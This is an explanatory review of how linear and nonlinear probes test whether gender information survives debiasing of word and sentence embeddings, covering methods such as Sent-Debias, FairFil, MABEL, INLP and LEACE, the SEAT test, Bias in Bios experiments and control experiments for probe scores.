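# Linear Probes as a Test for Gender Information in Debiased Sentence Encoders

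## Sentence encoders, gender debiasing and the linear probe

A sentence encoder is a model that turns a sentence or short text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called an embedding. Programs that rank web pages or sort job applications can use embeddings instead of the words, so they also receive any gender information the embeddings contain. Debiasing is any change to data, training or embeddings meant to reduce gender information or gender stereotypes.

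To test whether debiasing worked, researchers often train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict gender from the altered embeddings. If the probe does much better than guessing, the embeddings still contain gender information. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, call linear probing the standard tool for detecting social bias in a language model's internal vectors. The procedure is simple, but the score is harder to interpret because it also depends on the texts, the labels and the kind of debiasing.

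### From text to embedding

An encoder first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. In BERT, the Google language model used in much of the debiasing work, a stack of layers then recomputes each token's vector using the vectors around it. The word "nurse" therefore gets different vectors in different sentences.

The result is one vector per token, which pooling reduces to one vector for the whole text. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, compared seven encoders using four kinds of pooling: the average of the token vectors, the largest value in each position, the last token's vector and, for BERT, the vector of a special marker token. This marker comes first in the text, and the sample code in Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), *FairLangProc*, takes the first vector.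 Hai and Li average over tokens instead. Two papers that name the same model can therefore be probing different vectors.

An embedding can pick up gender from an explicit marker in the text, such as "she", "father" or "Mary", or through association. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) made this distinction in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* for word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. "Nurse" is not female by definition in the way that "brother" is male, yet its vector lay closer to "woman" than to "man". The positions of occupation words on the axis from "she" to "he" had a correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' judgments of how stereotyped each occupation was.

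Gender can also link two words that both seem neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Deleting every "she" from a text would not remove this association.

### How the debiasing methods work

The oldest family subtracts a direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the two vectors in each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A single direction, g, explained the majority of the variation. Two operations follow:

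- Neutralize: for a word w that ought to be neutral, subtract its component along g, giving w − (w·g)g, and rescale the result to length one.
- Equalize: adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutralized word is equally far from both.

"Grandmother" keeps its gender under this scheme. Only the neutral words lose theirs.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, carried the idea over to sentences with a method named Sent-Debias. It has four steps. They list gendered word pairs. They find natural sentences containing those words, in sources as different as Wikipedia, Reddit and the dialogue of *Friends*, and swap the gendered word to make a twin of each sentence. They encode the sentences and use principal component analysis to find k directions v₁, …, vₖ that capture the gender variation. Finally, from each new sentence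 embedding h they subtract its projection onto those directions:

ĥ = h − Σⱼ (h·vⱼ)vⱼ

"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" leaves out the equalizing step because nobody can list all the sentences that would need it. Nobody can list all the neutral sentences either, so the method subtracts the projection onto the gender subspace from every sentence's embedding, including sentences like "she gave birth to me" that should arguably keep their gender. Accuracy with BERT on a sentiment task fell from 92.7% to 89.1%.

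Subtraction removes only what lies along the chosen directions, and Hai and Li cite work in which linear debiasing masked gender information without removing it. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a later related method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which chooses its directions by repeatedly training classifiers to predict gender.

A second family trains on gender-swapped text. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, leave the encoder alone and put a small neural network, the filter, on top of it. For a sentence such as "He is good at playing his basketball" they make the twin "She is good at playing her basketball", encode both, and pass both through the filter to get outputs d and d′. The training objective is contrastive: it rewards the filter when d matches its own twin better than it matches the twins of other sentences in the batch. With a learned similarity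 score s and a batch of N sentences, the quantity to maximize is the average over i of

log [ exp s(dᵢ, d′ᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ exp s(dᵢ, d′ⱼ) ) ]

Twins differ only in their gendered words, so training favors a filter that keeps the rest of the meaning and drops the gender. A second term penalizes any information d still shares with the embedding of the gendered word.

Cheng and colleagues make a large assumption, that the gendered words in a sentence are the only cause of its gender bias. If "nurse" leans female by itself, both twins lean female because both contain the word, and the contrastive term does not penalize a lean they share.

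*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) retrains the encoder itself. It uses entailment pairs, in which a first sentence (the premise) implies a second (the hypothesis), and keeps only pairs with at least one gendered term. It adds a gender-swapped copy of each pair and combines three losses. A contrastive loss pulls each premise toward its own hypothesis and away from others in the batch. An alignment loss penalizes the squared difference between the premise-hypothesis similarity in the original pair and that in the swapped pair. An optional third loss trains the model to predict hidden words, which preserves its general language ability. The alignment loss addresses stereotypes at least in part, because it increases if "the man is at work" is closer to "the engineer is at work" than "the woman is at work" is.

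Adversarial training, the third family, adds two classifiers on top of the encoder. One predicts the task label, such as occupation, and the other, the adversary, predicts gender. Training improves the adversary while changing the encoder so that the occupation classifier does better and the adversary does worse. He and colleagues count this among the task-specific methods, which need training texts labelled for gender. An adversary that ends at chance is weak evidence that the debiasing worked, because the encoder has adapted to that particular adversary. A proper check needs a new classifier, trained after the encoder has stopped changing.

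### SEAT, the earlier yardstick

According to He and colleagues, the original Sent-Debias and FairFil papers measured bias only with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which May and colleagues introduced in 2019. Neither paper used a probe to test for gender information.

SEAT puts single words into bland templates such as "This is Katie" or "That is happy" and compares the embeddings. Take two sets of target sentences, X with male names and Y with female names, and two sets of attribute sentences, A about careers and B about family. For each target x, compute its average cosine similarity to A minus its average cosine similarity to B, and call this s(x). The effect size is

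d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A score of zero means that male and female names are equally associated with careers. The mean absolute score over six gender tests is 0.354 for BERT without debiasing, 0.256 for Sent-Debias and 0.150 for FairFil, so both methods appear to reduce bias.

A SEAT effect size (d) of zero is poor evidence that gender is gone, because SEAT measures only whether gender lines up with a few chosen attributes. Suppose an encoder stores gender along a direction at right angles to everything else in the embedding, with male sentences on one side and female sentences equally far out on the other. Every cosine with a career or family sentence is then the same for both genders, so d is zero. Yet a classifier using only that direction separates male from female sentences perfectly.

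May and colleagues say that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence, and Liang and colleagues repeat the warning about their own results. The test is also erratic, which makes it a poor way to rank encoders. For BERT, the association of gender with mathematics versus art was highly significant (p = 0.00001), while science versus art, nearly the same contrast, was not (p = 0.14). One of the tests in the Sent-Debias average, which pairs gendered terms with career and family, got worse after debiasing, rising from 0.108 to 0.437 in absolute size. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also objects that the Sent-Debias scores lack statistical significance and so cannot establish a reduction. MABEL beat its rivals on most of the other bias tests that He and colleagues ran, but it scores 0.499 on SEAT, worse than BERT with no debiasing.

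### The gender probe

A probe replaces the hand-picked attributes with labelled examples. Given an embedding e, it computes

p(gender = woman | e) = sigmoid(w·e + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in e, b is a single constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that minimize the average log loss over the training texts, where the loss is −log p for a text about a woman and −log(1 − p) for a text about a man. The loss is about 0.1 when the right answer gets a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when it gets 0.1. Geometrically, the probe is another gender direction, w, with a cut-off point. Labelled texts determine this direction, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten word pairs.

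This is the two-class version of the probe that Alain and Bengio (2016) defined for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They insisted that the probe must never influence the model, so the encoder's weights stay fixed and only w and b change. If the encoder could change too, the log loss would push gender information into the embeddings, and a high score would show only that the encoder can learn gender when trained to. When He et al. trained a linear layer to predict occupation from BERT embeddings, they got 79.6% accuracy with the encoder frozen and 84.1% when they trained the encoder too.

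There are two reasons to keep the classifier linear. First, Alain and Bengio point out that fitting it is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and a low score is not an accident of optimization. Second, a large neural network used as a probe might learn to infer gender from scattered clues, and its score would then reflect the probe's abilities as much as the encoder's. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises this concern, adds that larger probes need more data, and describes the goal of probing as measuring how easily a property can be decoded.

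*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports the opposing argument that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of the information in a representation. This objection is strong for debiasing, because claiming that an embedding contains no gender information implies that no classifier can recover it, and a linear probe is among the weakest classifiers. If a linear probe recovers gender, the claim is false, but if it fails, a nonlinear classifier might still recover it.

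### One test from start to finish

Most of the experiments need many texts with a known gender, and the usual source is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). De-Arteaga and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines in which a name precedes "is a" and an occupation. This gave 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 tokens. They took the occupation label from the opening sentence, which they then cut from the text. They took the gender label from the pronouns, so it is binary, which they acknowledge leaves some people out. They also made a "scrubbed" version without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". Later studies do not always use identical texts; for example, He and colleagues could collect only 206,511 biographies.

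A complete test of a debiased encoder on such data goes like this.

1. Divide the biographies into training, validation and test sets. De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65%, 10% and 25%, and removed duplicate biographies of the same person beforehand.
2. Run every biography through the original encoder, with its weights frozen, and store the embeddings. Do the same with the debiased encoder. If the debiasing method itself learns from gender labels, let it use only those of the training set.
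3. Fit a gender probe on the original training embeddings, using the validation set to choose settings.
4. Fit a second probe, of the same form and by the same procedure, on the debiased training embeddings.
5. Score each probe on its own version of the test set, and compare the two scores with each other and with chance.

Only a separate test set shows whether the probe can detect gender in unseen texts. The standard BERT embedding has 768 numbers, and with that many weights a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of 700 training texts perfectly, even a random one.

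Step 4 needs the most care because reusing the first probe would make subtraction methods look far too effective. Deleting the direction that probe uses can ruin its score even when gender is still readable along another direction. The second probe must therefore be trained anew so that it can detect that direction.

Chance accuracy also depends on the class balance. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the Bias in Bios test set, so a classifier that answers "man" for every surgeon is right 85.4% of the time without using the embeddings. Researchers can balance the classes, which puts chance accuracy at 50%, or report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random woman's text above a random man's. The AUC at chance is 0.5 whatever the class balance.

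De-Arteaga and colleagues did an early version of this measurement without a debiased encoder. From the scrubbed biographies, they sampled 1,000 men and 1,000 women in each of 21 occupations, so that neither the overall gender balance nor the occupation could help predict gender. A logistic regression on word-presence vectors still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy. A recurrent neural network reached 68.2%, and the words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother", which the scrubbing had left in.

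Whether to scrub gendered words from the test sentences depends on the aim of the debiasing. A probe that finds gender in "she trained in Leeds" shows that the debiasing failed if the aim was to make gender impossible to recover from the encoding, but not if the aim was to remove stereotypes and keep stated gender, as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' work.

### Gender probes and task probes

Papers use "linear probe" for two different experiments on these biographies. A gender probe predicts gender, and a lower score means that gender is harder to predict from the embeddings. A task probe predicts something else from the frozen embeddings, usually occupation. High accuracy is desirable for a task probe, and bias is assessed by comparing its errors for women and men. One measure is the TPR gap, which for surgeons is the difference between the shares of female and male surgeons that the classifier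 correctly identifies as surgeons. The linear probing experiment in *MABEL* uses a task probe, so it measures how well occupation can be predicted from the embeddings of women's and men's biographies, but not how well gender can be.

One of the two results can change without the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural occupation classifier gave the word "women" a weight above zero even in occupations with little or no TPR gap.

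## Experiments that recover gender after debiasing

Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly trained new classifiers on debiased text representations and predicted gender well above chance. Only some of these classifiers were linear. Some experiments predict a person's gender, and others predict whether a word or an occupation is stereotypically male or female. The older debiasing methods did badly in these tests. Some methods from 2025 and 2026 bring a new classifier close to chance, but the embeddings then predict occupation less well.

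### Stereotypes in debiased word embeddings

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two sets of debiased word embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues had produced the first by neutralizing and equalizing word vectors, a procedure known as hard debiasing. The second came from GN-GloVe, a 2018 method that trains embeddings from scratch and pushes gender information into the last coordinate, which users can then drop.

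Gonen and Goldberg labelled each word male or female using its vector from before debiasing. They projected that vector on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and the sign of the projection determined the label. For GN-GloVe, they took the labels from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", so the labels reflect gender associations. "Petite" and "sassy" were among the most female words, and "burly" and "rookie" among the most male.

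They took the 2,500 most male and 2,500 most female words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies a new word by its distance from training words. It can draw a curved boundary, so it was not a linear probe. Chance accuracy was 50% because there were equal numbers of male and female words.

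The classifier's accuracy in predicting the stereotype of the test words fell from 98.25% to 88.88% after hard debiasing, and from 98.65% to 96.53% with GN-GloVe. Hard debiasing raised the error rate from under 2% to 11%, but the classifier could still usually tell which side of the deleted direction a word had been on.

In a second experiment, Gonen and Goldberg used k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance, to split the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups. The groups matched the original gender labels for 92.5% of the words after hard debiasing (99.9% before) and for 85.6% with GN-GloVe (100% before). Because k-means doesn't use the labels, the stereotype must still be one of the main ways these words differ. GN-GloVe does worse than hard debiasing on the classifier test but better on the clustering test.

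Some algebra shows why so much survives. If w and v are two word vectors of length one and g is the gender direction, then subtracting the gender component from both changes their similarity from w·v to

w·v − (w·g)(v·g)

Hard debiasing lowers the similarity between two words with gender components of 0.2 each by only 0.04 (before rescaling). "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg measured this by counting the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the word's original lean was 0.741 before hard debiasing and 0.686 after.

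These accuracies apply to the 5,000 most stereotyped words, about a fifth of the hard-debiased vocabulary. A classifier would presumably do worse on milder words. Still, the general pattern has held up. Without training a classifier, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* that deleting one direction from three kinds of word embedding brought neutral words' gender components close to zero but left associations between groups of words in place.

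### A new classifier after adversarial training

Hard debiasing removes a direction chosen in advance. Adversarial training instead trains the encoder to prevent a classifier from predicting gender from any part of the representation. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether the information is still in the representation when that classifier fails.

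The gender experiment used 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets from a collection of 436 Twitter users. Annotators had judged the users' gender from their names and photographs. The researchers deleted mentions of other users from the tweets. A small recurrent network then turned each tweet into a vector, and its main task was to predict whether the tweet had contained a mention. Women wrote half the tweets in each class of the main task, so the class labels did not help predict gender, and chance accuracy for gender was 50%.

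The adversary was a neural network with one hidden layer. A gradient-reversal layer between the adversary and the encoder flipped the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reached the encoder. The adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% during training, so the debiasing appeared to have succeeded completely.

Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its vectors. The attacker had the same nonlinear design as the adversary and predicted gender with 58.5% accuracy. An attacker on an encoder trained without an adversary had reached 60.1%, so adversarial training had removed only 1.6 of the 10.1 points above chance. A network trained directly to predict gender from the tweets reached 67.7%.

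The two identical networks probably got such different scores on the same vectors because the encoder had adapted to its own adversary. Elazar and Goldberg tested another explanation, that the encoder had removed gender information only from the tweets it trained on. They trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. Accuracy was still 58.1%, so even the encodings of the training tweets contained gender information.

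They also tried stronger adversaries, with larger hidden layers, more weight in the training objective, or several adversaries at once. Five adversaries gave the best result for gender, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.1%, but accuracy on the main task was 1.3 points lower than with one adversary. This was the lowest attacker accuracy of 14 settings, so chance may partly explain it. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task. No setting worked best for all the attributes they tested, which also included age and race.

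### How debiasing can make gender easier to predict

Hard debiasing deliberately leaves gender in words such as "she" and "father". Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) found in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* that this can slightly raise the accuracy of a gender probe on whole texts.

They trained a recurrent network on fixed GloVe word vectors to predict occupation in the Bias in Bios collection. Then they froze the network and trained a logistic classifier on its last hidden layer to predict the gender of each biography's subject. Unlike the two experiments above, this one used a linear probe.

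Prost and colleagues compared four inputs: ordinary GloVe vectors, hard-debiased vectors, ordinary vectors with explicitly gendered words removed from the text, and "strongly debiased" vectors. Strong debiasing subtracts the gender component from every word's vector, including those for "he" and "she", and then equalizes the gendered pairs. Both words in a pair then have the same vector, so the network receives identical input for "he trained in Leeds" and "she trained in Leeds".

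| Input to the network | Gender probe accuracy | Occupation accuracy | Average TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.86 | 0.818 | 0.091 |
| Hard-debiased | 0.88 | 0.807 | 0.119 |
| Scrubbed text | 0.68 | 0.804 | 0.070 |
| Strongly debiased | 0.66 | 0.817 | 0.069 |

Prost and colleagues explain the rise from 0.86 to 0.88 as a removal of noise. They defined the gender component of a biography as the average of its words' projections on the gender direction. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary GloVe the gender components of these words vary a lot. The averages for men's and women's biographies were −0.166 and −0.138, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. When they counted only the gendered words, a cut-off at zero clearly separated men's biographies from women's. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' components to zero, which leaves only the signal from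 the gendered words.

The histograms fit this explanation but do not prove it, because the network does not have to average its words. Its attention layer can pick out "she" and ignore the rest, which may be why the probe already did so well with ordinary GloVe. The increase is also only two points, and Prost and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. The 20-point drop with strong debiasing is much more reliable.

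Men make up 54% of the biographies, so always guessing "man" would score 0.54. The probe scored 0.66 after strong debiasing, but most of the difference could come from information about occupation, which the network needs because its task is to recognize occupations. Occupation predicts gender well enough that a classifier that used only the occupation and guessed its majority gender would be right about 63% of the time, based on the counts that Prost and colleagues list for each of the 28 occupations.

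### Occupation stereotypes in BERT

The experiments described so far used fixed word vectors or small recurrent networks. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues, 2024) adapted Gonen and Goldberg's test to BERT sentence embeddings and applied it to two older debiasing methods, Sent-Debias and INLP.

They put occupation words into neutral sentences, encoded the sentences with a frozen BERT, and trained a small network to predict how stereotypically male or female people consider each occupation, using ratings from Bolukbasi and colleagues. The task is a regression scored by mean squared error on test occupations, so a higher error means less recoverable bias. Always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.0197, which is the expected error for an embedding with no usable information about the stereotype.

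Kenneweg and colleagues ran two probes on each embedding. The linear probe was a single unit with a sigmoid output, and the nonlinear probe had three hidden layers of 20 units. They tested BERT without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on three standard tasks, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and QNLI (whether a passage answers a question). Each cell in the table gives the linear probe's loss first and the nonlinear probe's loss second.

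| Encoder | CoLA | SST-2 | QNLI | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00677 / 0.00315 | 0.00473 / 0.00259 | 0.0103 / 0.0070 | 0.0047 / 0.0018 |
| Sent-Debias | 0.00705 / 0.00258 | 0.00482 / 0.00254 | 0.0108 / 0.0049 | 0.0046 / 0.0020 |
| INLP | 0.01635 / 0.00593 | 0.01539 / 0.00110 | 0.0166 / 0.0029 | 0.0157 / 0.0021 |
| Twin penalty | 0.01100 / 0.01310 | 0.00989 / 0.00856 | 0.0202 / 0.0191 | 0.0159 / 0.0159 |

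Dividing a probe's loss by 0.0197 and subtracting the result from one gives the share of the variation in ratings that the probe explains. After CoLA fine-tuning, the linear probe explains about 66% of the variation for BERT and about 64% for Sent-Debias. Sent-Debias had improved BERT's average score on the SEAT association test, but a linear probe still recovers occupation stereotypes almost as well as it does without debiasing.

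INLP does far better on the linear probe, which explains only 17% of the variation, as expected from a method that chooses what to delete by training linear classifiers. The nonlinear probe still explains about 70% after INLP, against 84% for BERT. This improvement is doubtful, since the INLP loss of 0.00593 has a standard deviation of 0.00524 over five runs. With SST-2 and QNLI, the nonlinear loss is lower after INLP than for BERT, so the probe recovered the stereotypes more accurately after debiasing. Anyone who ran only the linear probe would have concluded that INLP had removed most of the bias.

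The last row is Kenneweg and colleagues' own method. They make gender-swapped twins of sentences from news articles and penalize BERT for the distance between the two embeddings. Here they applied the penalty in both additional pre-training and fine-tuning, except in the last column, where they applied it only in pre-training. This is the only method in the table that raises the nonlinear loss substantially in every setting. With QNLI, both probes do about as badly as guessing the average.

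These high losses may also be due to smaller embeddings. Kenneweg and colleagues point out that the network could satisfy the penalty by shrinking every embedding, and they train it on a second task at the same time to prevent this. If some shrinkage happens anyway, the probe would learn more slowly, because its learning rate is fixed. Since it trains for at most 50 passes through the data, it could then finish with a higher loss even though the stereotypes were still there. Rescaling all the embeddings to the same size before training the probes would test this explanation.

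Kenneweg and colleagues say that the test can detect bias but cannot guarantee its absence. It also covers only stereotypes about occupations, so it cannot show whether a particular person's gender can be recovered from a sentence about them. A related linear test in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* is less informative because, for debiased versions of BERT, accuracy rises and falls from layer to layer with no clear trend.

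### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has returned to predicting a person's gender from a biography, usually with nonlinear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, encoded 399,423 biographies from Bias in Bios with a frozen BERT and trained new neural networks to predict gender from the embeddings. Before any debiasing, the networks predicted gender correctly 99.4% of the time, as expected, because the biographies still contained their pronouns.

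The next experiment used LEACE, a 2023 method designed to prevent every linear classifier from detecting gender. A new neural network still predicted gender with 98.6% accuracy, so by this nonlinear test LEACE had removed almost no gender information. Occupation accuracy barely changed, falling from 80% to 79.8%.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, is designed to make men's and women's embeddings indistinguishable as whole distributions. It searches for a projection onto an r-dimensional subspace of BERT's 768-dimensional embedding space. It measures the distance between the two projected groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best-performing version applies LEACE before the search.

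As r gets smaller, accuracy falls for both gender and occupation. With 450 dimensions left, the new classifier still predicted gender correctly 76.2% of the time, and occupation accuracy had dropped to 74.7%. With 150 dimensions, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation. With 50 dimensions, both were 54.1%. Always guessing the same gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so at this point the classifier could recover almost no gender information, but the embeddings had also lost much of their value for recognizing occupations.

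Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, get a better exchange rate. They train an encoder to turn an embedding x into a new vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z together with the gender label. The objective has two terms:

loss = (average squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (statistical dependence between z and gender)

The decoder receives the gender label separately, so z does not need to contain it. The first term preserves everything else about the text, and the second penalizes whatever gender information z retains. Raising λ removes more gender information but makes reconstruction less accurate.

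After training, Simai and colleagues fit new classifiers to z. On BERT embeddings, gender accuracy was around 56% while occupation accuracy was about 74%, some eight points better than LEOPARD had managed at a similar gender score. For three generative language models, with the token vectors averaged, they report the following:

- GPT-2: about 58% for gender and 70% for occupation.
- DeepSeek (7 billion parameters): about 57% and 76%.
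- LLaMA (1 billion parameters): about 63% and 81%.

The LLaMA figure is well above what a constant guess would score, but a classifier could do about as well from the occupation alone. Simai and colleagues' proof of perfect erasure assumes that gender is independent of everything worth preserving, which they acknowledge is idealized. The assumption is false in Bias in Bios, because most of the nurses are women and most of the surgeons are men. An embedding that identifies occupations accurately will usually reveal something about gender too.

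These figures come from specialized erasure methods that train on gender labels. More familiar debiasing methods still do poorly at removing gender information. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured description length instead of accuracy and found that most debiasing applied after pre-training left gender easy to extract from BERT and RoBERTa.

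*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe to track debiasing step by step in image embeddings rather than text embeddings. The embeddings were produced by the vision-language model CLIP from photographs of faces. A logistic gender probe had 94.66% accuracy on the original embeddings. SFID, an earlier debiasing method, finds the 100 of the 512 coordinates that are most useful for predicting gender and overwrites them with neutral values. This reduced the probe's accuracy only to 94.04%.

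Zhao and colleagues' alternative, SPD, uses INLP to find whole directions and projects them out. The probe's accuracy was 92.86% after SPD removed one direction, 67.66% after five and 59.25% after ten, so CLIP evidently stores gender redundantly, along several directions. These results don't establish how many directions would have to be removed from a sentence encoder, but the same redundancy would explain why subtracting a few directions did so little in Sent-Debias.

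### Recoverable gender and the decisions of a system

A successful probe proves that gender is recoverable from an embedding, but not that any system using the embedding relies on gender. For example, an encoder could store occupation along some directions and gender along another. A gender probe on its embeddings would be almost perfect, but an occupation classifier that gave the gender direction zero weight would make the same predictions if only the gender coordinate changed.

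If no classifier of any kind can predict gender from a representation, then a decision that depends only on that representation cannot depend on gender. Elazar and Goldberg use this argument to justify trying to remove gender. The converse does not follow, because a decision may ignore gender information that a classifier could recover. Elazar and Goldberg also say that classifiers with recoverable gender information "likely condition on" it, but their attacker's success at recovering gender does not show this. Gonen and Goldberg more carefully say that a classifier for job applications would have ample opportunity to pick up gendered cues after debiasing.

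To find out whether a system uses gender information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the system's decisions change. Prost and colleagues came close to doing this when they swapped one set of word vectors for another. Their four TPR gaps rise in the same order as the four gender probe accuracies, which suggests that the occupation classifier was using gender. But there were only four cases, and the inputs also differed in other ways. For example, scrubbing removes words along with the gender information.

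Saillenfest and Lemberger's results show that a gender classifier's accuracy can fall while the TPR gap stays about the same. They trained occupation classifiers on LEOPARD's output and computed the root mean square of the TPR gap across occupations. It was 0.156 for the original BERT embeddings and 0.104 with 350 dimensions left, where the gender classifier had 67.4% accuracy. Cutting the embeddings to 250 dimensions lowered that accuracy to 59.7%, but the TPR gap barely changed, at 0.106.

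## Control experiments for a high probe score

A gender probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the encoder. Most of the texts may be about men, the probe may have memorized names that recur in the test set, or the word "she" may appear in every text about a woman. Each of these problems has a control experiment, and which ones are needed depends on the claim. Showing that gender can be recovered from an embedding takes fewer controls than showing that the encoder learned a stereotype.

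### Unequal classes and lucky scores

The majority-class baseline always predicts the more common gender, which is right for 85.4% of the surgeons in Bias in Bios. Suppose a probe correctly identifies 98% of the male surgeons but only 30% of the female surgeons. Its accuracy is 0.854 × 0.98 + 0.146 × 0.30 = 0.88, less than three percentage points above the baseline. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is (0.98 + 0.30)/2 = 0.64, compared with 0.5 for any constant guess.

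A score slightly above 0.5 may still be luck. If a probe's scores are unrelated to gender, its AUC on a test set of n₁ women and n₂ men averages 0.5, with standard deviation

σ₀ = √[ (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂) ]

This formula assumes a fixed probe and a single test set. Many experiments instead use cross-validation, where each text is used once for testing and otherwise for training. Hai and Li ran their whole cross-validation procedure on random noise in place of embeddings, and the AUC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the formula predicts. They had also repeated the procedure with five random splits of the same data. Treating the five repeats as independent experiments raised a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to at least 22%.

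Their remedy is to multiply σ₀ by 1.4. With 150 women and 150 men, the AUC then has to exceed about 0.58 to count as evidence of gender information. (A score below the threshold raises separate questions about sample size.)

### Gender markers and repeated material

Gender is trivial for a probe to detect when sentences contain explicit markers such as "man" or "woman". Hai and Li built 340 pairs of template sentences that differed only in such a marker and ran them through six language models, including BERT and the much larger Qwen2.5-7B. The gender probe had an AUC of 1.000 on every model.

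A perfect score like this cannot rank encoders. The AUC exceeds 0.997 once the centres of the two classes are four standard deviations apart, and the measured distances for gender ranged from about 8 to 19.

Repeated material is a subtler problem. If the researcher splits the texts at random, the same first name, template or occupation can appear in both the training and the test set, and the probe can use what it has memorized about that item. The control is a grouped split:

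1. List whatever recurs across texts, such as names, templates, occupations or authors.
2. Put all the texts that share an item on the same side of the split, and keep gender-swapped twins together.
3. Train and test the probe again, and compare the score with that from a random split.

A large drop in score means the probe was relying on the repeated items. Hai and Li grouped their sentences by template context and kept twins together, but they had only eight pairs of gender markers, so the same markers appeared in training and testing. Their probe could have succeeded by recognizing those few words. To test for a more general gender direction, one could train the probe on "he" and "she" and test it on "father" and "mother".

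Gonen and Goldberg's experiment on debiased word embeddings does well by this standard, because none of the test words appeared in training. Elazar and Goldberg's result is more open to doubt, because their tweets came from only 436 users. If the same user's tweets were in both the training and test sets, some of the attacker's 8.5 points above chance could have come from traits of individual writers.

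### Untrained encoders

Another control keeps the encoder's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random numbers. The researcher runs the same texts through this untrained encoder and trains a new probe on the output.

A linear probe can score above chance even on an untrained encoder, because the embeddings still carry information about the words in a text. The encoder gives "she" a random starting vector, but it uses the same one every time. Averaging the token vectors leaves a trace of that vector in the embedding, which the probe can learn to detect.

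*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard methods appeared to find responses to social emotions in a dead fish. With B untrained encoders, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of untrained encoders that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The lowest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 untrained encoders and 0.0099 with 100. The paper tried the test on linear probes that used BERT's averaged token vectors to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomly initialized copies.

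If a gender probe scored 97% on a trained encoder and 95% on untrained ones, most of its success would come from the words in the texts. That would undermine a claim that the encoder had learned much about gender in training. But a debiased encoder with these scores would still fail to hide gender, because any program that received its embeddings could recover it.

### Random labels and selectivity

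Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. They worked with ELMo, an encoder from just before BERT, and with probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task goes like this:

1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn at roughly the real frequencies, and use it wherever the word occurs.
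2. Train a probe of the same design on these random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Since the random labels have no linguistic pattern, a probe can predict them only by memorizing a label for each word. A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer had 97.3% accuracy on the real labels but also 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have learned nearly any labelling of the vocabulary.

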